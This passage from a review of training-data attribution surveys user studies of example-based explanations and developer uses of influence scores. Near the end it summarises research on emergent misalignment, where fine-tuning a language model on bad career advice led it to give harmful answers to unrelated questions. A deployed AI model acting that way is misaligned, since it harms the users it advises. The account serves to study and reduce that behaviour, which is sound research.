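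The AIDE study came closer to an objective test by planting labelling rules in a spam filter's training data. One rule was that any message shorter than 30 characters with a question mark counted as spam. For messages that fitted this rule, 88% of AIDE's supporting examples also followed it, compared with 52% for ordinary influence functions and 22% for relative influence. The study did not ask the volunteers to work out the rule from the examples.

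### Finding planted words

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, asked people to find a planted fault. They trained a model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, but first changed the training reviews so that certain words predicted the label. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews. In another, they replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common first names. In the third, they left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

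The participants were nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing who had experience with similar models. They knew that the fault was a link between sentiment and particular words, but not which words. Each of them did three tasks, with a different type of explanation and a different kind of planted word each time. In each task they saw explanations for ten reviews that the model had misclassified, and they could type in their own text to see how the model responded. The averages were:

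| Participants saw | Accuracy in identifying the planted words | Times they tried the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| The misclassified review with important words highlighted | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Influential reviews without highlighting were almost useless to the nine students, who found an average of 3.7% of the planted words. The average would be the same if one student had found a third of the words and the other eight had found none. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that most participants gave up early with these explanations because they had to work out for themselves what made a long review influential.

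With only nine participants and no significance test, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be due to chance. The gap between 3.7% and the other two results is less likely to be. Both sets of influential reviews came from the same method, relative influence, so better influence scores can't explain the improvement. The highlighting probably gave participants a word to suspect, which they could then test by typing new sentences into the model.

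Nearly every positive training review in the version with adjectives contained a planted word, so worthless scores could have produced a similar list, as with the wolves in snow. The experiment therefore measured how well people could find a pattern in the examples, and provides little evidence about whether the method chose the right ones.

The researchers had the same difficulty with a classifier that tended to mistake harmless tweets for hate speech. When they read the influential training tweets, they saw nothing unusual. But when they collected the highlighted words from the influential examples for many mistakes, the list included "white", "you", "@" and the exclamation mark. Hiding the word "white" changed the prediction for a third of the tweets that contained it, while hiding a random word or symbol changed 1.8% of predictions.

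Reading whole examples worked better when the pattern was easy to see. Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and noticed that the influential training questions often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?". They changed these test questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should have reversed every answer, but only 23% of the model's answers changed. This suggests that the model relied on the form of the question without properly using its meaning.

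Highlighting individual words also can't fully explain models that compare two sentences by how many words they share, because no single word shows that pattern. In an automatic test on such a model, the top highlighted word in the influential examples was a shared word in only 38% of cases, compared with 17% for a random choice. Choosing the training examples by similarity instead raised this to between 72% and 81%.

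### Users of language models

A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that showed influential training text to users of language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, the October 2026 study of grammar, had no human participants.

The results for film reviews suggest that such an experiment could easily fail. Specialists who knew they were looking for individual words rarely found them in whole reviews, and the connection between a training passage and a language model's answer can be much less obvious than a repeated word. Highlighting the parts of each passage that contributed most would be worth trying. The experiment would also need to compare the influential passages with those found by keyword search. Users may well prefer the keyword results even when those passages had less effect on the model, so asking which list they find more helpful would not be enough.

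## Experiments with similar examples chosen in other ways

In most experiments on example-based explanations, researchers chose training examples by a criterion other than influence, usually similarity to the input. These experiments can't show whether influence scores are useful. But people use influential examples and examples chosen in other ways in much the same way, by comparing a few of them with the input. The results therefore give some idea of how influence-based explanations could help readers, and of how a simple search for similar examples can already help them.

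### Predicting the model

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, asked 631 people to predict the outputs of an image classifier. Each question showed a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and participants said which one the classifier had picked. They never learned whether they were right. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was wrong on two thirds of them.

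Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. A person who recognised every object and always assumed this would predict all of the classifier's correct answers and none of its mistakes. The participants predicted 85% of its correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes. The more familiar the categories were, the better they predicted the correct answers and the worse they predicted the mistakes.

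Their remedy, Bayesian teaching, picks training images by their expected effect on a learner. A second image model stands in for the learner. The method considers sets of four training images, two from each category, and favours those sets that would lead the learner to the classifier's answer:

P(set of examples) ∝ P(learner gives the classifier's answer | photograph, set of examples).

Bayesian teaching picks images by estimating how they will affect the person who sees them, whereas an influence score estimates how an example affected the model. The images Bayesian teaching picks may therefore have had little effect on the classifier.

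Some participants saw these examples together with heat maps:

| Participants saw | All photographs | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 49.8% | 85.3% | 32.5% |
| Selected examples and heat maps | 55.0% | 78.9% | 44.0% |

The combination made people less likely to expect agreement, but this effect seems to come from the heat maps. Across all conditions, heat maps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes, while examples did not significantly affect predictions of either correct answers or mistakes. Carefully selected examples did better than random ones when the classifier was right, especially for unfamiliar categories, but not when it was wrong. The examples mostly strengthened people's existing expectation that the classifier would be right.

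The overall gain also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The full explanation lowered people's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points when the classifier was right and raised it by 11.4 points when it was wrong. At those rates, it improves predictions overall only if the classifier is right less than about 64% of the time. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would fall from about 80% to 75%. People might behave differently if mistakes were rare, and someone whose job is to find mistakes might accept the drop in overall accuracy.

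In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) used pictures that people find easy. Their 149 participants predicted whether a classifier would label a picture as related to baseball, in three rounds of 20 pictures, and learned the classifier's answer after each prediction. In the second and third rounds, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours on a map of the classifier's internal features. In the last round, this group predicted 14.3 of the 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for the group without neighbours.

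The difference was highly significant, but the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in every round. Anyone who recognised baseball and always expected the classifier to agree would have scored about 14 without needing an explanation. People without neighbours scored lower, presumably because they tried to guess when the classifier would fail and often guessed wrong. People with neighbours scored roughly 14.

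People who saw neighbours also did better when more of the four matched the classifier's answer, which suggests that many of them treated the neighbours as votes. This is a sensible way to predict a classifier that uses the same features used to choose the neighbours, but people can do it without knowing what those features are. A few participants did form ideas about the features, including one who decided that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves.

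Participants also had to say whether each picture really was about baseball, and seeing the neighbours made them worse at this. In the group with neighbours, accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first round to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately picked pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect is probably smaller for ordinary pictures. Still, the result shows that examples meant to explain a classifier can change how people interpret the input.

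In both experiments the examples were on the screen while people made their predictions. The experiment in *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) was closer to the usual test of simulatability. Its 100 participants studied 20 training images with heat maps and the model's labels, then predicted the model's labels for 15 new images from four similar classes. Bayesian teaching selected the training images for half of the participants, and I-CEE selected them for the other half. I-CEE estimates which visual concepts a user relies on and looks for examples that would correct the user's likely errors.

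I-CEE improved people's predictions of the model's labels by 11.5% on road signs but made no significant difference on four species of auklet, a seabird. On the six of 15 test birds that the model misclassified, people correctly predicted its label 46.3% of the time with I-CEE and 40.3% with Bayesian teaching. This amounts to about one more correct prediction for every three people, and Rong and colleagues report no significance test for it. They also did not test a group that saw no examples.

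The researchers first showed every participant only two of the four classes, then used examples tailored to a simulated user with that gap. They did not measure what each participant knew. The result on road signs supports the modest conclusion that examples work better when they supply what a reader is known to lack.

These three experiments are the most relevant to influence-based explanations because they measured understanding of the model. Influence scores don't depend on who reads the explanation. A dog breeder may learn nothing from a photograph of an ordinary terrier, even if it had a large effect on the classifier, so a list of examples chosen by exact scores could still do little to improve simulatability.

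### Accepting or rejecting a label

Other researchers have measured whether examples help people decide if a model's output is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people an image with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heat map. Others saw the three training images of the predicted class that were nearest to the input in the classifier's internal representation.

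On ImageNet, which covers a thousand everyday categories, people who saw neighbours were right 76.08% of the time, compared with 72.44% for people who saw only the confidence score. On 120 breeds of dog, people who saw neighbours did worse, scoring 57.20% compared with 61.71%.

There is some doubt about the advantage on ImageNet. Neighbours did significantly better than two of the three kinds of heat map, but the paper does not report a significant advantage over confidence scores alone. Before every question, all participants also saw a definition of the predicted label and three random training images that the classifier had confidently and correctly given that label. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of examples close to the input beyond that of general examples of the class.

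The dog result combines two opposite effects. A third of the test photographs were adversarial, which means the researchers had altered them almost imperceptibly to make the classifier fail. Another third were ordinary photographs that the classifier had mislabeled. Because two thirds of the labels were wrong, a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than either group did.

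On the ordinary dog photographs, people did best with neighbours. When Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen weighted the results by how often each kind of photograph occurs in practice, people with neighbours reached 82.88%, compared with 81.14% for a rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence. People with heat maps or only a confidence score did worse than the rule. The harm came from the adversarial photographs, where confidence scores alone worked best and both neighbours and heat maps tended to make people accept the wrong breed.

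The researchers' examples suggest why. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see the mistake. When it confused a Bernese mountain dog with a Gordon setter, the neighbours looked almost the same as the input to anyone who didn't know the breeds.

Knowing how the explanations worked did not seem to change the results. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet, the six who used neighbours averaged 76.67% and the five who used heat maps averaged 68.00%.

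One way to address the confusion over breeds is to show people the alternatives. *PCNN* (2023) describes an experiment with 600 photographs of birds, half of which the classifier had mislabelled. Each participant saw 30 of them and accepted or rejected the label using five neighbours but no confidence score. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted class. The other saw neighbours from five different classes, all among those that the system considered most probable. People judged the labels more accurately when the neighbours came from several classes.

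Examples have also helped people outside image classification. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations that listed important features made people rely too much on the AI and didn't improve their decisions. Examples led to better decisions than the feature lists did, and helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone.

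In all of these tasks, people judge whether the output is correct, which they can do without knowing anything about how the model works. Someone who rejects "lorikeet" after comparing the birds is using the training images as reference pictures, and lorikeet photographs from outside the training set might have worked just as well. An influence-based list would help with this task to the extent that its examples happen to be good reference pictures, whether or not the influence scores were accurate.

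### How wrong a mistake looks

Examples can also change how people judge a model's mistakes. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments in which 349 people rated how correct a classifier's labels for handwritten digits were. Some of them were shown nearest neighbours from a "twin system", which pairs a neural network with a search for training images in which similar features contributed to the output. In both experiments, the people who saw these neighbours rated the misclassifications as more correct than the others did. People also trusted the classifier less as its error rate rose above 4%.

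*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in a series of experiments from the same research group. Examples affected only how people saw the classifier's errors, not how they rated its correct labels. They also didn't raise trust in the classifier, which fell as people saw more errors.

People still recognised the errors as errors, and the shift may not be a mistake. Someone who sees a 1 that the classifier read as a 7, next to three 7s of nearly the same shape, learns that the error was understandable and can fairly call it "less wrong". However, finding a label more reasonable doesn't help someone decide whether to reject it. The same shift could matter more when the error is hard to see.

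Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, made a classifier's errors harder to see by using digits that participants couldn't read. The 96 participants, all native English speakers from the United States, Britain and Ireland, judged the classifier's labels for Arabic numerals and for numerals in the Kannada script of southern India. Everyone saw a typical image of each numeral at the start and three nearest neighbours beside each label, and rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the neighbours were.

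| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that people recognised as correct | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people recognised as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of neighbours for correct labels | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of neighbours for errors | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People missed more than half of the Kannada errors, yet they rated the neighbours shown with those errors as more helpful than not. Ford and Keane suggest they may have been rating how easy the task felt. Either way, users' opinion that examples helped them is weak evidence that the examples did.

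Ford and Keane conclude that the examples didn't help people spot errors in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't show that, because everyone saw examples, so there is no record of how many errors people would have found without them. It does show that a large gap remained between people who knew the numerals and people who didn't, even when they saw three neighbours.

Ford and Keane also describe the neighbours, in a figure caption, as training images that "influenced the classification made". The twin system finds images that are similar in the features behind an output, but it doesn't estimate how training on those images affected the model. If researchers use similarity and influence interchangeably, participants are unlikely to distinguish them.

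A later experiment tested whether other examples from the same class would work better. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) looked for typical members of the predicted class. They built a prototype P for each class by taking the median value of every pixel across its training images, and identified the regions of the image that mattered most to the classifier. They then ranked each candidate N in the class by

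loss = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²,

where Mᵢ is a mask that keeps one important region and ρ is a constant. The three candidates with the lowest loss, and therefore closest to the prototype in those regions, became the explanation.

Ninety-eight people judged labels for Kannada numerals, half of them wrong, with either these examples or ordinary nearest neighbours:

| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
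|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Average rating of errors (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Share of labels judged rightly | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per label | 15.7 | 12.9 |

People shown typical examples were better at spotting errors than people shown ordinary neighbours. They were also faster, and no worse at accepting correct labels. They didn't trust the system more or find the explanations more helpful. The study again had no group without examples, so typical examples may have helped people, or ordinary neighbours may have misled them.

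The formula has no term for the input, so unless an earlier step narrows down the candidates, everyone who asks why a numeral was classified as a 4 will see the same three 4s. So on this task, people did better with examples that were farther from the input and explained less about the particular output. A close neighbour of a misread digit is often odd in the same way, while a typical 4 shows what the digit lacks.

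Several influence methods favour examples close to the input. FastIF scores only near neighbours, and AIDE gives similarity four times the weight of influence. The examples they choose may therefore make the model's errors look more reasonable, as nearest neighbours did in an experiment with Arabic numerals. Plain influence functions tend to pick unusual examples that the model fits badly, and these probably wouldn't show a reader what is typical of a class either.

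### Opinions of the system

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) reports the largest experiment of this kind. It measured what 1,150 users thought of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. When the network failed, some users saw other people's drawings of the intended object ("normative" examples), and others saw similar drawings of different objects ("comparative" examples).

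Users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it was more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve users' opinions. The researchers suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people.

Users' opinions of the network's ability improved just after it had failed, which is a reason not to treat those opinions as a measure of understanding. A user who sees a dozen neat drawings of a kangaroo may blame their own drawing. They could be right, but the examples contain little evidence about the network. Comparative examples are more informative because they show what the network may have mistaken the drawing for, but they pleased users less reliably. A developer who chose explanations by user ratings might therefore discard the more informative kind.

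The result also differs from that of the AIDE study, in which all 33 volunteers said that contrasting examples improved their understanding. Those volunteers had just had a lesson on how AIDE uses contrast, whereas QuickDraw users saw the examples during a game.

These opinions matter for influence-based explanations mainly as a warning about evaluation. Zhou and colleagues likewise measured an attitude, finding that examples with high influence raised trust in good models.

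### Sources behind a language model's answer

Many AI systems now retrieve documents when a user asks a question, and a language model uses them to write its answer. The system can then show the documents as sources. They influenced the answer as part of the model's input, and they may never have been in its training data. Two experiments from 2026 tested how people respond to these sources.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, an interface that splits a language model's answer into separate claims, matches each with evidence in the source papers, and marks unsupported claims and omissions. They had NASA researchers edit drafts that a language model had written about Mars missions, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations that opened the relevant passage. They analyzed data from 26 participants after excluding 12 others for reasons such as rushing through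 the tasks.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 = draft left unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability of the interface | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drops in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the differences in reliance and confidence were not. Participants became more suspicious of the model but kept about as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that participants had too little time, and that learning the interface took effort that could have gone into editing.

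The PaperTrail experiment measured reliance by counting changed words. This measure does not distinguish a participant who checked a sentence against the evidence and rightly left it alone from one who never checked it, and it treats a careless rewrite as independence. The experiment therefore shows a gap between trust and editing, but not whether PaperTrail led to better or worse texts.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, had 21 crowd workers compare pairs of answers to the same question. One answer drew on relevant passages. The other drew on passages covering only part of the topic or only on the model's memory. Workers chose the answer they trusted more, then saw the pair with an explanation and chose again. They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without an explanation and in 165 of 300 with one.

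This increase is large, but the explanations nearly revealed which answer was better. Workers read beside some of the weaker answers that the text had "no traceable origin", while the better answer came with a list of passages. They may have reacted to the warning rather than to anything in the sources. The 300 comparisons also came from few people, and the six who completed every set of questions supplied 60% of them.

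Łajewska and Balog report, based on workers' comments, that source lists increased trust mainly on factual questions. Some workers wrote that they couldn't verify numbers without citations, and others that sources don't matter for a subjective question such as which Marvel film is best. Slightly more workers switched from the weaker answer to the better one when each statement was linked to its source (27 cases) than when sources were listed for the whole answer (23).

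Showing people influential training text could work quite differently from showing them retrieved sources. Readers can use a retrieved source to confirm an answer because it usually contains the claim. Chang and colleagues found that the training passages that most raise the probability of a fact often don't state it. A person who used such passages as citations would find many answers unsupported, including correct ones. The PaperTrail result probably carries over better, since a list of influential passages would also give busy people more to read without making the original task any quicker.

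### When examples expose a mistake

In these experiments, examples helped people confirm correct outputs more reliably than they helped them find mistakes. The difficulty of the task, the reader's expertise and the presence of competing classes could each affect whether a list of examples exposes an error.

Suppose people accept a label when they rate the examples at least 7 out of 10 for similarity to the input. They might rate the nearest lorikeet 4 for similarity to the bee-eater, so they reject the label "lorikeet". For a dog with the wrong breed label, they might rate the nearest dog of the predicted breed 8, so they accept the label. If they could also see the nearest dog of the true breed, and rated it 9, they would have a reason to reject the label. A breeder might not need the second picture, because a breeder already knows what the true breed looks like and would rate the dog of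 the predicted breed 5.

On this account, difficulty matters because classes in hard tasks look alike, and either expertise or examples from competing classes can help people tell them apart. This fits the results with adversarial dogs, the missed Kannada errors and the benefit of showing birds from several classes. It also fits the success of showing typical Kannada numerals, which made the predicted class look less like the misread input.

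Other results fit less well:

- Neighbours from the predicted breed alone helped non-experts with ordinary dog photographs, a hard task. But about 71% of those photographs were ones that the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence, so the weighted score mostly rewarded people for accepting correct labels.
- In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, people saw examples from both candidate classes and still didn't predict mistakes any better. Bayesian teaching selected those examples to lead people to the classifier's answer, so they would have argued for the wrong class whenever the classifier was wrong. Participants also had to predict the classifier's answer, and a clearer view of the true class doesn't help with that.
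- Everyone in the experiments by Kenny, Ford and colleagues could read Arabic numerals, and examples still made errors seem less wrong. Expertise apparently protects people from accepting an error, but not from finding it more reasonable.
- Baseball pictures are easy, and the neighbours often came from the competing class, yet people became worse at recognising baseball. This is the hardest result to explain. Participants may have started to mix up what the picture showed with what the classifier would say, since they answered both questions about every picture.

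Difficulty alone is therefore a poor explanation of when people catch a wrong label. Expertise and competing classes explain it better, but this explanation was fitted to a handful of results after the fact. None of these experiments varied both together, and the studies also differ in how the researchers picked the examples.

If the account is right, a list of supporting examples will often have the same effect as a list of neighbours from the predicted class, because most supporting examples tend to have the predicted label. It should make correct outputs easier to accept and wrong ones a little harder to reject. Adding opposing examples might help, but they may not show what the true class looks like, since a wrong label or an unusually large gradient can make an example oppose an output. Showing one neighbour from each probable class does illustrate the true class, and it requires no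 influence scores.

Examples from competing classes help less when the model predicts the right label for a bad reason. The engineer with the arthritis model could look at neighbours from healthy knees, correctly accept every label, and still miss the hospital tag unless they noticed that the healthy knees don't have one.

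## What developers want from influence scores and what they have done with them

The experiments with people tested explanations that researchers had already designed, but one research group asked practitioners in two studies what they would want from such explanations. In the first, *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as health care and employment. Six built models and four used models built by others. None of the ten knew about training data attribution, so none used it.

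The four users mainly had trouble judging when to trust a system. One used a chatbot to learn about unfamiliar subjects and didn't know enough to tell whether its answers were right. Another, a doctor, was curious about the training data but called looking at it a "luxury" that takes time. The doctor also thought a back-and-forth with the system was unrealistic, but would have liked to see cases similar to the patient's, which a nearest-neighbour search can supply. The chatbot users were interested in training examples that would help them ask better questions.

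The developers were much closer to the kind of user that influence methods require. They mostly used standard models and spent their time on the data. There they found wrong or missing labels, outdated records, dates that had been parsed as ordinary numbers, and differences between the training data and the cases the model was later used on. They hoped attribution could help them find such faults. One doubted that a single training example would be informative in a large data set and wanted to see relevant data at the level of a "collection".

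### A survey of 31 developers

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used the same ten interviews to design a survey, which 31 model developers completed. They imagined working on two products, an app that identifies birds and an app that scores people's credit. For each product they saw one case that the model had misclassified, in a mock-up of a debugging tool, and chose what the tool should show them about the training data. They could set three things:

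| Setting | Share of the developers' choices |
|---|---|
| What happens to the training examples | More weight 39%, removal 38%, a changed label 23% |
| How to measure the effect | Loss 48%, probability of the true class 26%, probability of the predicted class 26% |
| How many examples to show | Ten 64%, five 16%, other numbers from three to nine 20%, one or two 0% |

Only the preference for ten examples was statistically significant. Ten was the most the tool allowed, so some developers may have wanted more. Nobody chose the standard combination of removal, loss and a single training example, but developers chose removal and loss with a group of examples 11 times out of 61.

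In their written answers, many developers suspected that the model had made its mistake because the training set lacked variety, and they wanted to collect new data. But influence scores rank only the examples already in the training set, so they can't directly identify photographs that are missing from it. The survey offered extra weight as a stand-in for new data because the researchers couldn't predict what each developer would add. Some developers also wanted to trace groups of similar errors, since one error might be part of a wider problem, and to know whether a fix would cause problems elsewhere in the model.

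The participants were stating preferences about a tool they had never used in their work. Nobody in the survey had to find the cause of an error or repair a model, so the results can't show that ten examples help more than one. The nine students who looked for planted words in film reviews saw groups of influential reviews and still found almost none of the words. Some survey participants tried every setting and submitted the one with the largest gain in performance, so their choices may reflect the two cases more than what they generally find useful. The researchers recruited the interviewees from their own network and the survey participants through contacts and social media, so neither group is necessarily typical.

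### Wrong labels and missing children

Developers can use influence scores to debug models, though in the best-known cases researchers planted the fault. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails and trained a logistic regression to recognise spam. They simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence, which estimates how much worse the model would do on an email if that email were missing from training. This repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and both orders beat random checking. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flipped labels.

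The formula suggests why training loss did less well. For logistic regression, the self-influence of an email is proportional to

p² xᵀH⁻¹x,

where x lists the words in the email and p is the probability the model gives to the label the email does not have. The second factor is large for emails with unusual words. Suppose a mislabelled email contains a rare word, and the model has used that word to fit the wrong label, so p is only 0.2. If the second factor is 50, the score is 2. An ordinary ambiguous email might have p = 0.5 and a second factor of 4, which gives a score of 1. Training loss would put the ambiguous email first (0.69 against 0.22), while self-influence puts the mislabelled one first.

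This is an advantage over the simplest alternative, but the test used a linear model, for which the influence formula is accurate. Two tests on neural networks don't show whether the network's training loss would have worked just as well. Bae and colleagues searched for wrong MNIST labels and compared influence only with random checking. More recently, Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of MNIST and compared attribution methods with one another. Their method did about as well as TracIn and found 3.83% more of the wrong labels on average than influence functions. Self-influence doesn't involve a test example, so a developer can use it to clean data without explaining any particular output.

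Koh and Liang's other case did start from an output. They trained a logistic regression on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, and a model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test set. For one misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The one who had not returned supported the correct answer, and the other three opposed it.

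The scores were so large because hardly any other patients in the training set constrained the model's weight for being a child. Inspecting the weights had not revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. A ranking by training loss would probably have failed too, because the model presumably fitted the three readmitted children fairly well. But Koh and Liang didn't break down the errors by age, which many developers would do first. Anyone who saw that the errors were concentrated among children could have counted the children in the training set and found four.

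### Word overlap in sentence pairs

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, took both steps that a developer would need. They tested the scores by retraining, then used them to look for a shortcut. They had trained BERT on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each test example, they removed a tenth of the training examples and retrained with five random seeds. The average changes in the model's confidence in its original prediction were:

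| Training examples removed | Sentiment | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting 10% | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most opposing 10% | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| Scores closest to zero, 10% | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Random 10% | −1.67% | +0.13% |

The supporting examples clearly mattered as a group. The effect of the opposing examples on sentence pairs is less certain, because its margin of error overlaps with that of random removal. Each test removed 1,000 examples, so the results provide little evidence about the four or five that a person would read.

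They then examined test pairs from HANS, in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. For "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager", the model correctly answered that the second sentence follows from the first. One of the training pairs that most supported this answer was "Because you're having fun" followed by the same sentence. The others were also on different topics, but the two sentences in each pair shared most of their words. This suggested that the model relied on word overlap and had not learned how active and passive sentences relate.

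To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to each training pair's influence and word overlap. A larger coefficient means overlap is more common at both extremes of the ranking. The coefficient averaged 0.0033 for HANS and 0.00065 for ordinary sentence pairs. When they added "not" to the second sentence of HANS pairs, the overlap coefficient fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the negation coefficient rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. The influential examples therefore changed sensibly with the input.

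However, the coefficient for overlap was nearly the same whether the model had answered that the second sentence followed or that it didn't, so it can't explain why the model gave one answer and not the other. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. A developer could test this further by changing how often overlapping pairs have each label, retraining, and seeing whether the answers on HANS change.

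A year later, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, tested whether a simple similarity search would have worked as well. They removed the top 50 or 500 training examples for each of 50 test examples, retrained, and measured the change in the probability of the original prediction:

| Examples chosen by | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
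|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Similarity (distance) | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Similarity (cosine) | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Relative influence | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |

Influence functions did better than similarity when the researchers removed 500 sentence pairs, but not when they removed 50. To save time, they computed influence only for the model's last layer, and a fuller calculation might have done better.

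They also repeated the search for word overlap, using HANS pairs for which the model had wrongly answered that the second sentence followed from the first. On average, the two sentences of a random training pair shared 40% of their words, compared with 43% for the pair ranked first by influence functions, 55% for relative influence and 56% for similarity in BERT's internal representation. So plain influence functions, which had suggested the shortcut, were only slightly better than random selection at finding examples of it. Similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds per test example, while influence over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes.

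Similarity scores from a general-purpose sentence model not trained on this task did no better than chance. The useful information evidently came from how the trained model represented the sentences, and a developer could obtain it without estimating influence.

### When a wrong list does little harm

A developer can treat a list of influential examples as a suggestion and test it by changing the data and retraining. Suppose influence scores point to five possible causes of a fault and only one is real. The developer can find it by testing all five, which takes five training runs. If someone refused a loan is given one of the five as the reason, there is an 80% chance that it is wrong, and the applicant usually has no way to find out. The interviews suggest that many users lack the time or knowledge to question the reason even if they have access to the data.

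This tolerance has limits, because retraining can expose a wrong suggestion but can't reveal a cause that the scores missed. A developer who doesn't suspect a hospital tag may also test the wrong thing. Nor does a successful repair prove that the examples caused the fault. FastIF's corrections, for example, worked by training further on selected examples. The check also needs two controls, random removal and a ranking that takes less compute.

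### Data changes that researchers measured

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran such a check in September 2026. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and another model judged about 45% of its answers to the test questions misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the data in different ways and retrained 12 times for each:

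| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Highest influence | About 40% |
| Lowest influence | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to a classifier | About 47% |

Neither training loss nor length predicted well which examples mattered. The influence scores were informative across the whole ranking. Models trained only on the most influential tenth gave misaligned answers about 20 percentage points more often than models trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the least influential tenth did so about 20 points less often. Part of this difference may arise because some models learned to give bad advice more thoroughly than others. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced the rate of bad advice on the original subject from about 95% to just under 80%.

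Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why the influential examples mattered. They had a language model rate the advice for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but choosing data by these ratings changed the model less than choosing it by influence. The influence scores therefore helped change the model but didn't give people a satisfactory explanation of it. The scores also seemed partly specific to the model they came from, since those from other models generally worked less well on OLMo.

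Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success with ordinary behaviours. They fine-tuned another version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove habits such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question and telling people that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods, including EK-FAC, ranked highest, and retrained. Most habits, apart from refusing harmful requests, declined no more than they did when examples were removed at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" near a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

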